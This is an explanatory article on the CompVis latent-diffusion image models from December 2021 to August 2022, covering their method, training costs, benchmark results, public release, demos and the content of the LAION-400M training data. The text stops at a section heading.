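# The CompVis latent-diffusion code and models, December 2021 to August 2022

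## How latent diffusion works and why it was cheaper

Latent diffusion is a method for generating images. One neural network removes noise step by step from a compressed version of a picture, and a second network turns the result into pixels. CompVis, Björn Ommer's computer vision group at Heidelberg University and later LMU Munich, published the method in December 2021 with its code and a set of trained models that anyone could download. In April 2022 the group added a much larger model that made images from text. Stable Diffusion, built on the same design, followed in August.

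In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Robin Rombach, Andreas Blattmann and colleagues (2021) wrote that they developed the method because training the best diffusion models had become too expensive for most researchers. Rombach and Blattmann contributed equally, and their co-authors were Dominik Lorenz, Patrick Esser and Ommer. The project page lists Esser under the company Runway and the other four under both universities. A year earlier, Esser, Rombach and Ommer had built VQGAN. Its autoencoder (a pair of networks, one compressing an image and the other reconstructing it) turned a picture into a small grid of codes, and a transformer generated such grids one code at a time. Latent diffusion kept that autoencoder with small changes and replaced the transformer with a diffusion model.

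### Diffusion in pixels

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, a program takes a real image $x_0$ and mixes it with random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

The step number $t$ typically runs from 1 to 1,000. As it rises, $\alpha_t$ shrinks and $\sigma_t$ grows, until almost nothing of the image is left. The network takes $x_t$ and $t$ as input and is trained to predict $\epsilon$; its loss is the squared difference between the true noise and the prediction. To make a new image, one starts from pure noise, uses the network to estimate the noise, removes some of it, and repeats. The network is usually a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks its input in stages and then enlarges it again.

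Each of those predictions runs over every pixel, which takes a lot of computation. Rombach and colleagues put the training time of the strongest pixel models at 150 to 1,000 days on one Nvidia V100 graphics processor, and the time to generate 50,000 images at about five days on the faster A100. Much of that computation goes into fine texture that viewers hardly notice. Most of the bits in a digital image describe this texture rather than what the picture shows. Changing the weights in the loss can reduce the emphasis on texture, but the U-Net still has to process every pixel in both training and generation. The group instead used a separate network, which needs less computation, to handle the texture before diffusion begins.

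### Two stages of training

The first stage trains the autoencoder. Its encoder $\mathcal{E}$ turns an image $x$ of height $H$ and width $W$ into a latent $z = \mathcal{E}(x)$, a smaller grid of height $h$ and width $w$ with $c$ channels, and its decoder $\mathcal{D}$ turns the latent back into an image. Each side of the latent is shorter than the image's by the downsampling factor $f = H/h = W/w$. A 256×256 image with three colour channels holds 196,608 values. At $f = 4$ with three channels, the latent measures 64×64×3 and holds 12,288 values, 16 times fewer. At $f = 8$ with four channels, it measures 32×32×4 and holds 4,096 values, 48 times fewer.

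An autoencoder trained only to minimise pixel differences tends to produce blurry reconstructions. The group therefore used a perceptual loss and a discriminator. The perceptual loss compares features that a pretrained network extracts from the original image and its reconstruction. The discriminator is a network trained to distinguish patches of real images from patches of reconstructed ones.

The latents also need some restraint, because the encoder could otherwise spread them over an arbitrarily wide range. The group tried two forms of regularisation:

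- **KL regularisation** makes the encoder output a mean and a variance for each latent value and penalises the distance of that distribution (its Kullback–Leibler divergence) from a standard normal one. The penalty has a weight of only about one millionth.
- **VQ regularisation**, short for vector quantisation, replaces each latent vector with an entry from a learned codebook, which has 8,192 entries in the main $f = 4$ model. This replacement happens at the start of the decoder, so the diffusion model works on the latents before rounding.

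KL autoencoders reconstructed images slightly better, but diffusion models trained on VQ latents produced better samples. The group could not fully explain the difference, and used VQ for most of its experiments.

After this stage the autoencoder stays fixed, and many diffusion models can share it. The second stage trains the denoiser on its latents, with the loss

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{E}(x),\,y,\,\epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1),\,t}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau_\theta(y)) \rVert_2^2\right]$$

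Here $\epsilon$ is the noise added during training, and $z_t$ is the noisy latent, mixed by the same rule as $x_t$ above. The step $t$ is chosen at random from 1 to 1,000. The condition, such as a caption or a class label, is $y$, and $\tau_\theta$ is the network that converts it into vectors. The U-Net $\epsilon_\theta$ predicts the noise. The squared double bars sum the squared errors over all latent values, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages the result over images, conditions, noise and steps. The subscript $\theta$ marks the weights that training adjusts, so the U-Net and the condition's encoder learn together. Apart from the condition, the only change from pixel diffusion is that $z$ replaces $x$. During generation, the U-Net runs many times on the small grid and the decoder runs once.

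The model can take in a condition in two ways. When the condition lines up with the image point by point, as a low-resolution photograph or a map of labelled regions does, the group stacked it onto the noisy latent as extra input channels. This method, called concatenation, suits tasks such as enlarging an image or filling in a missing part (inpainting).

Text has no such alignment, and for it the group built cross-attention layers into the U-Net:

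$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The queries $Q$ come from the U-Net's features, one for each position in the grid. The keys $K$ and values $V$ come from $\tau_\theta(y)$, one pair for each token of the prompt, and $d$ is the length of a key. For each position, the layer compares the query with all the keys, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and returns the weighted sum of the values. One part of the picture can therefore draw mostly on the word "dog" while another draws on "beach". The same layers accept a class label as a single vector of 512 numbers.

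### How much compression is best

Comparing such models takes a measure of image quality, and the usual one is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. A pretrained image classifier, Inception-v3, converts a large set of real images and a large set of generated ones into feature vectors. FID then compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the two sets, with $r$ for real and $g$ for generated:

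$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

Lower scores are better. The score describes a whole set of images and cannot rate a single one. *DiffusionBench* (Leng, Singh and colleagues, 2026) notes that it also changes with how the images are resized. The score has become less informative now that the best models score between 1 and 2.

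The results also depend on the number of sampling steps. The group mostly used DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit models), a sampler that can skip most of the 1,000 noise steps used in training. It uses the predicted noise to estimate the clean latent, $\hat{z}_0 = (z_t - \sigma_t \epsilon_\theta)/\alpha_t$, then adds the same noise back at a lower level $s$, giving $z_s = \alpha_s \hat{z}_0 + \sigma_s \epsilon_\theta$. Because $s$ doesn't have to be the next step down, sampling can take 50 to 250 steps instead of 1,000.

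Rombach and colleagues trained six models on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, at $f$ = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. Each is named for its factor, so LDM-8 is the latent diffusion model with $f = 8$. LDM-1 works directly on pixels. All six had between 391 and 396 million parameters, and each trained on a single A100 for 2 million steps. LDM-1 and LDM-2 improved slowly. LDM-32 stopped improving early because its autoencoder had thrown away too much information. LDM-4, LDM-8 and LDM-16 did well, and at the end of training LDM-8's FID was 38 points better than LDM-1's.

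The 38-point gap is between models trained for the same number of steps but on different amounts of data. LDM-1 processed 7 images per step and LDM-8 processed 64, so over the whole run LDM-1 trained on 14 million images and LDM-8 on 128 million, or about 11 and 100 passes through ImageNet's 1.28 million pictures. The group also plotted quality against computing time, up to 35 V100-days, and found a similar pattern, so the advantage holds for a fixed compute budget. But this does not show that a pixel model would end up 38 points worse with enough training.

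An inpainting test comes closer to separating the two effects, because each model had made six passes through the data. The pixel model reached an FID of 24.74 and took 20.7 hours per pass, while a VQ model at $f = 4$ reached 14.99 and took 7.0 hours. So the latent model processed images faster and also learned more from each one.

### What the training cost

The group's comparison with ADM, OpenAI's pixel-space diffusion model of 2021, gives the best idea of the saving. The figures are for 256×256 ImageNet images:

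| Model | Diffusion training (V100-days) | Autoencoder training (V100-days) | FID | Images per second on an A100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADM, 250 steps | 916 | none | 10.94 | 0.12 |
| LDM-8, 200 steps | 79 | 66 | 17.41 | 1.9 |
| LDM-4, 250 steps | 271 | 29 | 10.56 | 0.7 |

LDM-8 used less than an eleventh of ADM's training compute, but its FID was clearly worse, and a longer run of 4.8 million steps only lowered it to 15.51. LDM-4 achieved a slightly better FID than ADM with a little under a third of the compute. Neither model combined the elevenfold saving with ADM's image quality, so it would be wrong to quote the two results together.

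Counting the autoencoders' training reduces the savings further. Rombach and colleagues list it separately, which is fair if many models share one autoencoder. Training everything from scratch would take 145 V100-days for LDM-8 and 300 for LDM-4, about a sixth and a third of ADM's total. All these numbers are rough, since the group trained on A100s and converted its own figures by assuming that one A100-day equals 2.2 V100-days. The two latent models differ in batch size as well as $f$. LDM-8 trained on 64 images per step, while the LDM-4 in the table, which the group added in the paper's April 2022 revision, trained on 1,200.

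The FIDs in the table come from sampling without guidance. In practice nearly everyone uses it, and the group's later models relied on classifier-free guidance, a technique from Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans. During training, the condition is sometimes blank, so that the same network learns to denoise with and without it. At each sampling step the network then makes both predictions, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

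$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing) + s\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau_\theta(y)) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing)\right]$$

Here $\varnothing$ is the blank condition and $s$ is the guidance scale. At $s = 1$ the formula gives the ordinary conditional prediction, and larger values push the image further towards the prompt. For LDM-4, a scale of 1.5 lowered the FID from 10.56 to 3.60. Recall, which measures how much of the variety in real images a model covers, fell from 0.62 to 0.48. Speed also fell, from 0.7 to 0.4 images per second, because each step needs two predictions.

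ADM's own form of guidance uses a separately trained classifier, and with it ADM reached an FID of 4.59 after a total of 962 V100-days. OpenAI also had a version that needed less compute because it generated a small image and then enlarged it with a second diffusion model. The group's own table lists this version at 349 V100-days and an FID of 3.85, compared with 300 V100-days and 3.60 for LDM-4 with its autoencoder. The saving in training compute over the strongest pixel-based competitor was therefore modest. Both systems reduced compute by running most of the diffusion below full resolution.

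Rombach and colleagues acknowledged two limits of latent diffusion. Each sampling step needs the result of the one before, so it was still slower than generative adversarial networks, which produce an image in one pass. The denoiser also cannot restore detail that the autoencoder loses, which matters for tasks that need pixel-level accuracy. The group suspected that this already limited its own image-enlarging models.

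### Are compressed latents still the best choice?

Recent work suggests that a good latent helps for reasons other than its small size. In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) replaced the encoder with a frozen vision network, pretrained to capture what an image shows, and trained only a decoder. They reached an ImageNet FID of 1.51 without guidance and 1.13 with it. Their latent for a 256×256 image has 256 vectors of 768 numbers, or 196,608 values, the same as the number of pixel values in the image. Yet the same denoiser did far worse on raw pixels. After 80 passes through the data, its FID was 30.56 on pixels and 2.16 on the latents. In *Scaling Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Tong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that such latents also worked better for text-to-image training than a leading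 compressed latent, the one used by the FLUX image generator. However, they reconstructed images less faithfully, especially images of text.

Pixel diffusion has come back. Li and He (2025), in *Back to Basics*, reached an FID of 1.82 with a plain transformer that works on pixels and predicts the clean image instead of the noise. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scale as a Modality*, have since reached 1.43 with a network that processes the image at several scales at once. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *PixelDiT2* that pixel models still learn more slowly than latent models. When Leng and colleagues trained many systems with one recipe for 80 passes through the training data, the best compressed latent reached an FID of 1.37, the best representation autoencoder 1.74, the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion 2.43, and three pixel models about 4. They expect older latents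 to catch up somewhat with longer training. The decoder may be easier to give up than the latent space. *Decoding Without a Decoder* (2026) describes latent models that predict the final pixels directly, which improved one model's FID from 1.12 to 1.06 and saved the computation used for decoding.

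## The first release in December 2021

CompVis created its code repository on GitHub at 16:56 UTC on 20 December 2021, according to the metadata of CompVis' *latent-diffusion* (2021). Its paper went up on the preprint server arXiv the same day. The group added more models in April and July 2022, so today's list is longer than the original, but readers can tell from the log of early changes when models were added.

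An early README, *Latent Diffusion Models* by ablattmann (Andreas Blattmann's user name), linked to nine autoencoders and nine diffusion models. It is undated, but it must be older than the inpainting section Esser wrote at 11:35 UTC on 21 December, which it lacks. Esser's *add inpainting model* (2021) added a tenth diffusion model and replaced a placeholder in the download script. Rombach then added instructions for training autoencoders. On 22 December, Blattmann's *add configs for training unconditional/class-conditional ldms* (2021) completed the settings for training five of the diffusion models and added an eleventh checkpoint. All this took less than two days. The times show when each author recorded a change, and the public may have seen it a little later.

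| Task | Training data | Latent | FID | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | CelebA-HQ | VQ, f = 4 | 5.11 | By 21 December |
| Faces | FFHQ | VQ, f = 4 | 4.98 | By 21 December |
| Bedrooms | LSUN | VQ, f = 4 | 2.95 | By 21 December |
| Churches | LSUN | KL, f = 8 | 4.02 | By 21 December |
| Images of a given class | ImageNet | VQ, f = 8 | 7.76 with a classifier | By 21 December |
| Text to image | LAION data, then Conceptual Captions | VQ, f = 4 | 16.79 | By 21 December |
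| Super-resolution | OpenImages | VQ, f = 4 | Not given | By 21 December |
| Layout to image | OpenImages | VQ, f = 4 | 32.02 | By 21 December |
| Landscapes, 512×512 | Landscape photographs | VQ, f = 4 | Not given | By 21 December |
| Inpainting | Places | VQ, f = 4 | 1.50 | 21 December |
| Landscapes, 256×256 | Landscape photographs | VQ, f = 4 | Not given | 22 December |

The scores come from different datasets and tasks, so they cannot rank the models against one another.

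The repository has an MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the code for any purpose as long as they keep the copyright notice. The README gave no separate terms for the checkpoints. Anyone could download them without registering, by direct link from the group's own server or from Heidelberg University's file-sharing service. The diffusion code drew heavily on OpenAI's published code for ADM.

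The group first listed training code under "Coming Soon". By 22 December, users could train KL autoencoders and the face, bedroom, church and ImageNet models. For VQ autoencoders, the group referred them to its older VQGAN repository. It provided no training settings for text-to-image, super-resolution or inpainting, so anyone retraining those models had to work from the paper and the finished weights.

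Rombach and colleagues chose the nine autoencoders from sixteen they had trained on OpenImages, a large public collection of photographs. They compared the sixteen by the FID between real ImageNet pictures and each autoencoder's reconstructions of them. The KL autoencoder at $f = 4$ scored 0.27 and the one at $f = 8$ scored 0.90, while the VQ autoencoder at $f = 16$ scored 5.15. Even people with no interest in the group's own image generators could use these files to train a new diffusion model without training the first stage, which had taken nearly half the compute for LDM-8.

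### Inpainting

Inpainting fills a masked region of an image to repair damage or remove something. The group trained its models on Places, a dataset of photographs of scenes, and followed the test protocol of LaMa, a specialised inpainting network from 2021. The test used 30,000 crops of 512×512 pixels.

The best latent diffusion model, whose U-Net had 387 million parameters, reached an FID of 1.50. LaMa's published score was 2.21. The group did not have LaMa's original test images, so it also ran LaMa on its own crops and got 2.23, which is the fairer comparison. The closest competitor was CoModGAN, a generative adversarial network, at 1.82. On the hardest images, with 40 to 50% of the picture missing, the latent model scored 9.39, CoModGAN 10.4 and LaMa 12.0.

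LaMa did slightly better on LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), scoring 0.134 on the same crops, compared with 0.137 for the latent model. LPIPS uses a neural network's features to measure how far each result is from the original photograph, so lower is better. Rombach and colleagues suggested that LaMa scored better because it gives a single answer, close to an average of the possible ones, while a diffusion model gives a different answer each time. A result that replaced the original hedge with a wall would get a worse LPIPS score, even if the wall looked convincing to someone who had never seen the hedge.

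The 387-million-parameter model took the FID lead only after fine-tuning at a higher resolution. Trained on 256×256 images, it first scored 2.40, worse than LaMa and about the same as a 215-million-parameter version at 2.37. The group noticed that its quality differed at 512×512, perhaps because of its extra attention layers. Fine-tuning it at that resolution for half a pass through the data lowered the FID to 1.50. The group reported no such fine-tuning for the smaller models, so it's hard to know how much the extra parameters contributed.

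In April 2022 the group added a user study to the paper. Participants preferred a latent diffusion model's result to LaMa's 68.1% of the time. They chose the latent diffusion model's result over the real photograph 21.0% of the time, and LaMa's over the real photograph 13.6% of the time. Images that nobody could tell from real ones would be chosen about 50% of the time.

### Super-resolution

Super-resolution enlarges an image and invents the missing detail. In its main test, the group enlarged ImageNet pictures from 64×64 to 256×256 pixels and compared the results with those of SR3, Google's pixel-space diffusion model for the same task. The latent model had 169 million parameters, and SR3 had 625 million. The latent model's FID was 2.8 when measured against real images from ImageNet's validation set and 4.8 against those from the training set. The paper gives only one figure for SR3, 5.2,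 so the latent model's lead could be 2.4 or 0.4, depending on which set that figure was measured against.

SR3 had the better Inception Score, 180.1 against 166.3. This score rises when a classifier confidently recognises each generated image and the images cover many classes. The group judged by eye that its own model produced more realistic textures and that SR3 kept fine structures more coherent. A simple regression network did better than both on PSNR, a pixel-by-pixel measure of accuracy, although its FID was worse, at 15.2. A blurry average gets a higher PSNR than sharp detail that is slightly out of place.

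The group also trained a pixel diffusion model for the same number of steps as its latent model and with about as many parameters. The FID, measured against the validation set, was 5.1 for the pixel model and 2.6 for the latent model. This comparison is better evidence for the latent approach than the one with SR3, because the two models differ in fewer ways.

All of these models learned from images shrunk by bicubic downsampling, which computes each pixel of the small image as a fixed weighted average of nearby pixels in the original. A model trained this way learns to reverse only that operation. Ordinary small photographs also have sensor noise, blur and blocky marks from JPEG compression, and a model trained without these flaws can treat them as detail. Rombach and colleagues found that their bicubic model did not work well on images outside its training conditions.

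They therefore trained another model, LDM-BSR, on images degraded in more varied ways. A program applied JPEG compression, camera noise, Gaussian noise, blur and several kinds of interpolation in random order, and the model learned to recover the clean image. The settings from the earlier paper that introduced this procedure degraded the images too much for the group's purpose, so it used milder ones. LDM-BSR is the super-resolution checkpoint that people could download from the repository. CompVis listed no score for it, and the FID of 2.8 is for the ImageNet model.

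Developers later built the super-resolution and inpainting checkpoints into popular tools. The AUTOMATIC1111 web interface for Stable Diffusion offered the super-resolution model as an upscaler called LDSR. Lama Cleaner, a free program for erasing objects from photographs, offered the inpainting model, which it called LDM, as an alternative to LaMa.

### Images from a class or a caption

The ImageNet checkpoint, which generates a picture of whichever class the user picks, was the LDM-8 from the longer training run, with an FID of 15.51. To improve on this the group used ADM's form of guidance, with a classifier trained on noisy latents. At each sampling step the classifier adjusts the noise prediction:

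$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau_\theta(y)) - s\,\sigma_t \nabla_{z_t} \log p_\phi(y \mid z_t)$$

Here $p_\phi(y \mid z_t)$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to the chosen class $y$. The gradient $\nabla_{z_t}$ gives the direction in which a small change to the latent would raise that probability fastest, and $s$ scales the gradient. With $s = 10$ the FID fell to 7.76, compared with 4.59 for ADM with its own classifier (ADM-G).

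The guided LDM-8 had a higher Inception Score than ADM-G, 209.5 against 186.7, so the classes of its images were easy to recognise. But its images were less varied. Guidance cut its recall from 0.63 to 0.35, compared with 0.52 for ADM-G. The classifier took little compute to train because it also worked on small latents. CompVis did not overtake ADM-G until the retrained ImageNet model of April 2022.

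Some of the remaining checkpoints generated faces, bedrooms and churches without any instruction. Another turned a layout of labelled boxes into a scene, and two turned maps of labelled regions into landscapes.

The December text-to-image model had 645 million parameters. The group pre-trained it on web images and captions from LAION and fine-tuned it on Conceptual Captions, a Google dataset of about three million captioned web images. Its FID on Conceptual Captions was 17.01 (16.79 in the README), against 22.61 for ImageBART, an earlier system by four of the same five authors. Rombach and colleagues called these results preliminary. FID also does not measure whether a picture matches its caption, which most users of such a model would care about.

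This model was also harder to try than the later one. The early README listed scripts for running the text model and most of the other conditional models as "Coming Soon", and the group offered a notebook on Google's Colab service in the meantime. In the paper's April 2022 revision, the 1.45-billion-parameter model replaced the earlier text model. The group tested the new model on a different dataset, MS-COCO, so the two models' FIDs are not comparable.

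### Societal impact and the comparison with GLIDE

The first version of the paper had a short statement on societal impact just before its conclusion. Rombach and colleagues called generative image models a "double-edged sword". They wrote that cheaper training and sampling would open the technology to more people and new creative uses, but would also make manipulated images, misinformation and spam easier to produce. They singled out deepfakes, noting that these harm women disproportionately. They also warned that such models tend to repeat or worsen the biases in their training data, and left open how far their own two-stage method did so. The April 2022 revision added the risk that a model might reveal its training images, a particular concern when people never consented to the collection of their data.

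The statement describes risks but no measures to reduce them, such as filtering the training data, limiting use or testing how someone might misuse the checkpoints.

OpenAI's paper *GLIDE* (2021), which appeared on arXiv the same day as the latent-diffusion paper, described a diffusion model that created and edited images from text. The full system had a main network of 3.5 billion parameters and a second network of 1.5 billion that enlarged its output. The Decoder reported that OpenAI withheld the large model and released a version with 300 million parameters. OpenAI's *GLIDE* repository included notebooks for text-to-image generation and inpainting.

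OpenAI trained the small model, GLIDE (filtered), on a reduced dataset. It removed images of people to make the model less useful for many kinds of misuse involving them, and also removed violent images and some hate symbols. About 67 million of several hundred million image-text pairs remained, according to OpenAI's *model card*, a document that describes a model's training and limits. Before publishing the model, OpenAI checked whether it reproduced training images. It also combined the model with a public program that steers diffusion with CLIP, OpenAI's network for matching images to text, because other people were likely to do the same. OpenAI found that the filtered model kept the biases of its data and might even amplify them.

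One argument for OpenAI's policy is that nobody can recall published weights. A company can monitor and block misuse on its own servers, but a downloaded model runs anywhere, so any protection must be in place before release. Removing people from the training data limits the model itself, whereas a written rule depends on users obeying it. The policy left outside researchers with a much weaker model, deliberately trained on data without people, and no way to examine the large one.

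CompVis had developed its method because few researchers could afford to train such models, and keeping the weights private would have undone much of the benefit. Most of its checkpoints were also narrow, and some added little to what was already public. Nvidia had released the weights of its face generator StyleGAN in 2019, and StyleGAN had a better FID on the FFHQ faces than the latent model (4.16 against 4.98). The CLIP-guided program that OpenAI used in its tests could already produce images from text.

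This defence is weaker for the inpainting model, which edits real photographs and had the best FID in the group's comparison. The model takes no prompt, so users cannot insert a chosen person into a scene, but they can use it to remove someone. The defence also depends on how capable the models were in December 2021, so it does not automatically apply to a stronger text-to-image model released under the same terms.

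OpenAI's filter had a weakness too, because others could continue training the model. LAION, the group behind the LAION datasets, fine-tuned the released GLIDE model on roughly 30 million more samples, leaving out images that its own metadata marked as unsafe. For a later version, LAION used about 2.5 million captioned images from public datasets and computing time donated by Stability AI, which went on to launch Stable Diffusion. LAION compared its model with OpenAI's original on the prompt "People are walking with umbrellas in the rain".

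## The April 2022 text-to-image model and its public demos

In April 2022 CompVis added a text-to-image model with 1.45 billion parameters and a retrained ImageNet model to its repository. The text-to-image model was public by 4 April, and the second version of the paper followed on 13 April. Its changelog lists new results for both models, a comparison with text-to-image systems published at the same time as the first version or later, and the user studies of inpainting and super-resolution. Both new models used classifier-free guidance, so the ImageNet model no longer needed a separate classifier.

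### Design and training

The April text-to-image model is more than twice the size of the December one, but its latents hold a third as many values. It uses the KL autoencoder with $f = 8$, whose latents are 32×32×4.

The tokenizer from BERT, Google's language model, first splits the text into words and word fragments. A transformer with 32 layers then turns up to 77 of these tokens into vectors of 1,280 numbers each, and the U-Net's cross-attention layers use the vectors at three resolutions (32×32, 16×16 and 8×8). The group took only the tokenizer from BERT and trained the transformer together with the U-Net, so the model learned what words mean from image captions alone.

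Training ran for 390,000 steps of 680 image-caption pairs each, or about 265 million pairs in total. LAION-400M has 414 million, so this was less than one full pass through the dataset. But LAION counts only 211 million images that measure at least 256 pixels on both sides. If the group skipped the smaller ones, it went through the rest about one and a quarter times.

Rombach and colleagues gave no compute total for this model. According to a caption in the paper, nearly all the models were trained on a single A100, but this is hard to believe for the April ones, which more likely used several processors at once. The ImageNet run took 271 V100-days, or about 123 A100-days at the group's conversion rate, and only 114 days passed between the two versions of the paper. On one processor, the run would have had to start before the first version came out. The text model probably took more compute.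 Scaling up LDM-8's compute by the number of parameters and training samples gives a crude estimate of about 190 A100-days.

### Measured results

The group tested the text model on MS-COCO, Microsoft's collection of captioned everyday photographs, using 30,000 samples from the validation set. It compared the results with published figures for GLIDE, for the transformer models CogView and Make-A-Scene, which generate images piece by piece, and for LAFITE, a generative adversarial network.

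| Model | Parameters | FID on MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|
| CogView | 4 billion | 27.10 |
| LAFITE | 75 million | 26.94 |
| April text-to-image model, no guidance | 1.45 billion | 23.31 |
| April text-to-image model, guidance scale 1.5 | 1.45 billion | 12.63 |
| GLIDE, guidance scale 3 | 6 billion | 12.24 |
| Make-A-Scene, guidance scale 5 | 4 billion | 11.84 |

The parameter counts come from the group, while OpenAI's own figures for GLIDE's two networks add up to 5 billion. With guidance, the April model scored close to two systems several times its size. The GLIDE score is for the full version, which OpenAI had withheld. Anyone could now download the April model, which had nearly the same FID.

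Most people, however, saw pictures made at higher guidance scales than the one used for the FID of 12.63. CompVis' example command uses a scale of 5, and the group used 10 for samples printed in the paper. Pictures made at those scales vary less, which worsens their FID.

The retrained ImageNet model is the LDM-4 that reached an FID of 3.60 at a guidance scale of 1.5. It trained for 178,000 steps, about 167 passes through the dataset. A scale of 1.25 arguably gave the more impressive result, with an FID of 3.95 and a recall of 0.55. That beat ADM with its classifier on both measures, which the guided LDM-8 from December had not done. The group had changed the downsampling factor, the batch size and the type of guidance together, so it's hard to tell how much each contributed.

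### From a prompt to a picture

*CompVis/latent-diffusion*, on the software index Ecosyste.ms, reproduces the README's instructions for the text-to-image model. After downloading 5.7 GB of weights, the user runs a script with the prompt "a virus monster is playing guitar, oil on canvas".

The tokenizer splits the prompt and pads it to 77 tokens, and the text transformer converts these into 77 vectors. It does the same for an empty prompt, which guidance needs. The script then fills a 32×32×4 latent with 4,096 random numbers. At each of 50 steps the U-Net predicts the noise twice, once with the real prompt $y$ and once with the empty one $\varnothing$. At a guidance scale of 5, the sampler combines the two as

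$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\varnothing + 5(\epsilon_y - \epsilon_\varnothing) = 5\epsilon_y - 4\epsilon_\varnothing$$

and uses the result to remove some of the noise. After 100 predictions in all, the decoder runs once and produces a 256×256 picture. The example command makes sixteen pictures in four batches of four. It also tells the sampler to add no fresh noise between steps, so the same starting noise always leads to the same picture.

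Users could ask for larger pictures, because the U-Net can run on a larger grid than it was trained on. CompVis gave the example of a sunset 1,024 pixels wide and 384 high, but warned that the prompt had less control over pictures of this size.

Katherine Crowson, a programmer who had built several public image generators, contributed two improvements in April. One made classifier-free guidance about twice as fast. The other was a sampler called PLMS, which needs fewer steps than DDIM for a good picture. In February Crowson, posting as RiversHaveWings (2022), had tried the same family of methods on another text-to-image model and found that it worked well with guidance. DDIM relies on the latest noise prediction alone. Once PLMS has made four predictions, it combines the latest with the three before it:

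$$\epsilon'_i = \frac{55\epsilon_i - 59\epsilon_{i-1} + 37\epsilon_{i-2} - 9\epsilon_{i-3}}{24}$$

Here $i$ counts the sampling steps. The earlier predictions show how the noise estimate is changing, so the sampler can take longer steps without drifting as far from the path that many short steps would follow.

### The demos and their first users

Running the script required a suitable graphics processor and some knowledge of Python. A developer known as multimodalart built a Hugging Face Space, a web page where visitors could run the model from their browser without either. The page used Gradio, a Python library for building such pages, and CompVis linked to it from the README. Other people used Colab, a service that runs code on Google's processors. One user, jstjohn (2022), shared a notebook titled *JSJ Latent Difussion Text To Image*, dated 10 April.

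According to a copy of the demo's code on Hugging Face, visitors typed a prompt and could request up to four pictures, no larger than 256×256, with up to 50 PLMS steps. The defaults were two pictures, 45 steps and a guidance scale of 5. The guidance slider was labeled "Diversity scale" and described as setting how different the pictures should be from one another, but raising it made them more alike.

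Crowson was among the first to test the model. On 4 April RiversHaveWings (2022) posted pictures made from OpenAI's demonstration prompts for GLIDE, including "a hedgehog using a calculator" and "a stained glass window of a panda eating bamboo". The prompt "a red cube on top of a blue cube" was a harder test, because the model has to give each cube the right colour and stack them in the right order. The next day rainisto (2022) generated logos for invented businesses, including a coffee shop called "Virginia Roast", and called the potential for design inspiration "quite incredible". One person replied that the results were the future of graphic design. Another reply came from someone who had been making billboard designs with the model the day before.

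These reactions show what impressed people at the time, but they are weak evidence of typical quality because users chose which pictures to post and nobody in these threads counted failures. Usage is even harder to estimate. The original Space's page, multimodalart's *latentdiffusion*, had 510 likes in October 2024, when the demo no longer worked. Visitors could use the demo without liking the page, so the number of users was probably much higher.

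OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 on 6 April, two days after Crowson's tests. It made larger and more convincing pictures, but people had to join a waiting list, and OpenAI kept the weights on its own servers. That same week, Weights & Biases' *Fine-Tuning CLOOB-latent-diffusion* described adapting another public latent diffusion model to a collection of paintings, which outside developers could not do with DALL-E 2 without its weights. In July OpenAI began inviting a million people from the waiting list, and in September it opened the service to everyone.

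### What was in LAION-400M

In a notice below the *Generate images from text with Latent Diffusion LAION-400M* demo, multimodalart warned visitors that the model might reinforce or worsen social biases. The notice described the training data as an unfiltered version of LAION-400M with only illegal content removed.

LAION had assembled the dataset from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It paired images with their alt text, the descriptions that website owners write for people who cannot see the images. It then used CLIP to convert each image and caption into vectors $u$ and $v$, and kept the pair if their cosine similarity was at least 0.3:

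$$\frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert} \geq 0.3$$

According to the dataset's paper, *LAION-400M* (2021), LAION chose the threshold by inspecting examples and also used CLIP to find illegal content. LAION removed the sexual images that this check classed as illegal but kept the others, marking them in the metadata so that anyone training a model could exclude them. According to multimodalart, CompVis did not exclude them.

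Six months before the April model came out, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe examined LAION-400M in *Multimodal datasets* (2021). They typed ordinary words such as "Aunty", "Latina" and "Nigerian" into LAION's search page and got pornographic images, including images of rape. To check whether the search engine was causing this, they also searched the captions directly. Of 34,516 entries whose captions contained "Desi", a word for people from South Asia, 11,782 (34%) had at least one term from a short list of sexual words in the caption or web address. LAION's CLIP-based tags marked 79% of those as unlikely to be sexual and only 164 as clearly sexual.

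The 34% figure is probably too high, because the word list included "hot", which a plain text search also finds in "photo" and "hotel". Some of the tags that looked wrong may have been right. Birhane and colleagues accepted that filtering would need better methods than theirs. Their image searches don't depend on the word list, so they are stronger evidence that the dataset contained a lot of pornography.

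Birhane and colleagues also showed how the similarity threshold could favour offensive captions. For a photograph of the astronaut Eileen Collins, CLIP scored "a portrait of an astronaut with the American flag" at 0.28, below the cut-off, and a caption calling her a "smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit" at 0.31. LAION's filter would have dropped the accurate caption and kept the sexist one. They wrote these captions themselves, so the example shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often it did.

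They also objected to the licence, which allowed almost any use of the dataset, including commercial use. They suggested limiting the dataset to non-commercial research while others studied its contents. LAION warned in its announcement that the collection was uncurated and meant for research, but the licence did not restrict it to research. The two sides were closer on the benefits of openness. Birhane and colleagues praised LAION for letting outsiders see the kind of data that large companies keep to themselves. LAION (2024) later argued that open datasets are safer because anyone can inspect them.

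### The demo's output filter

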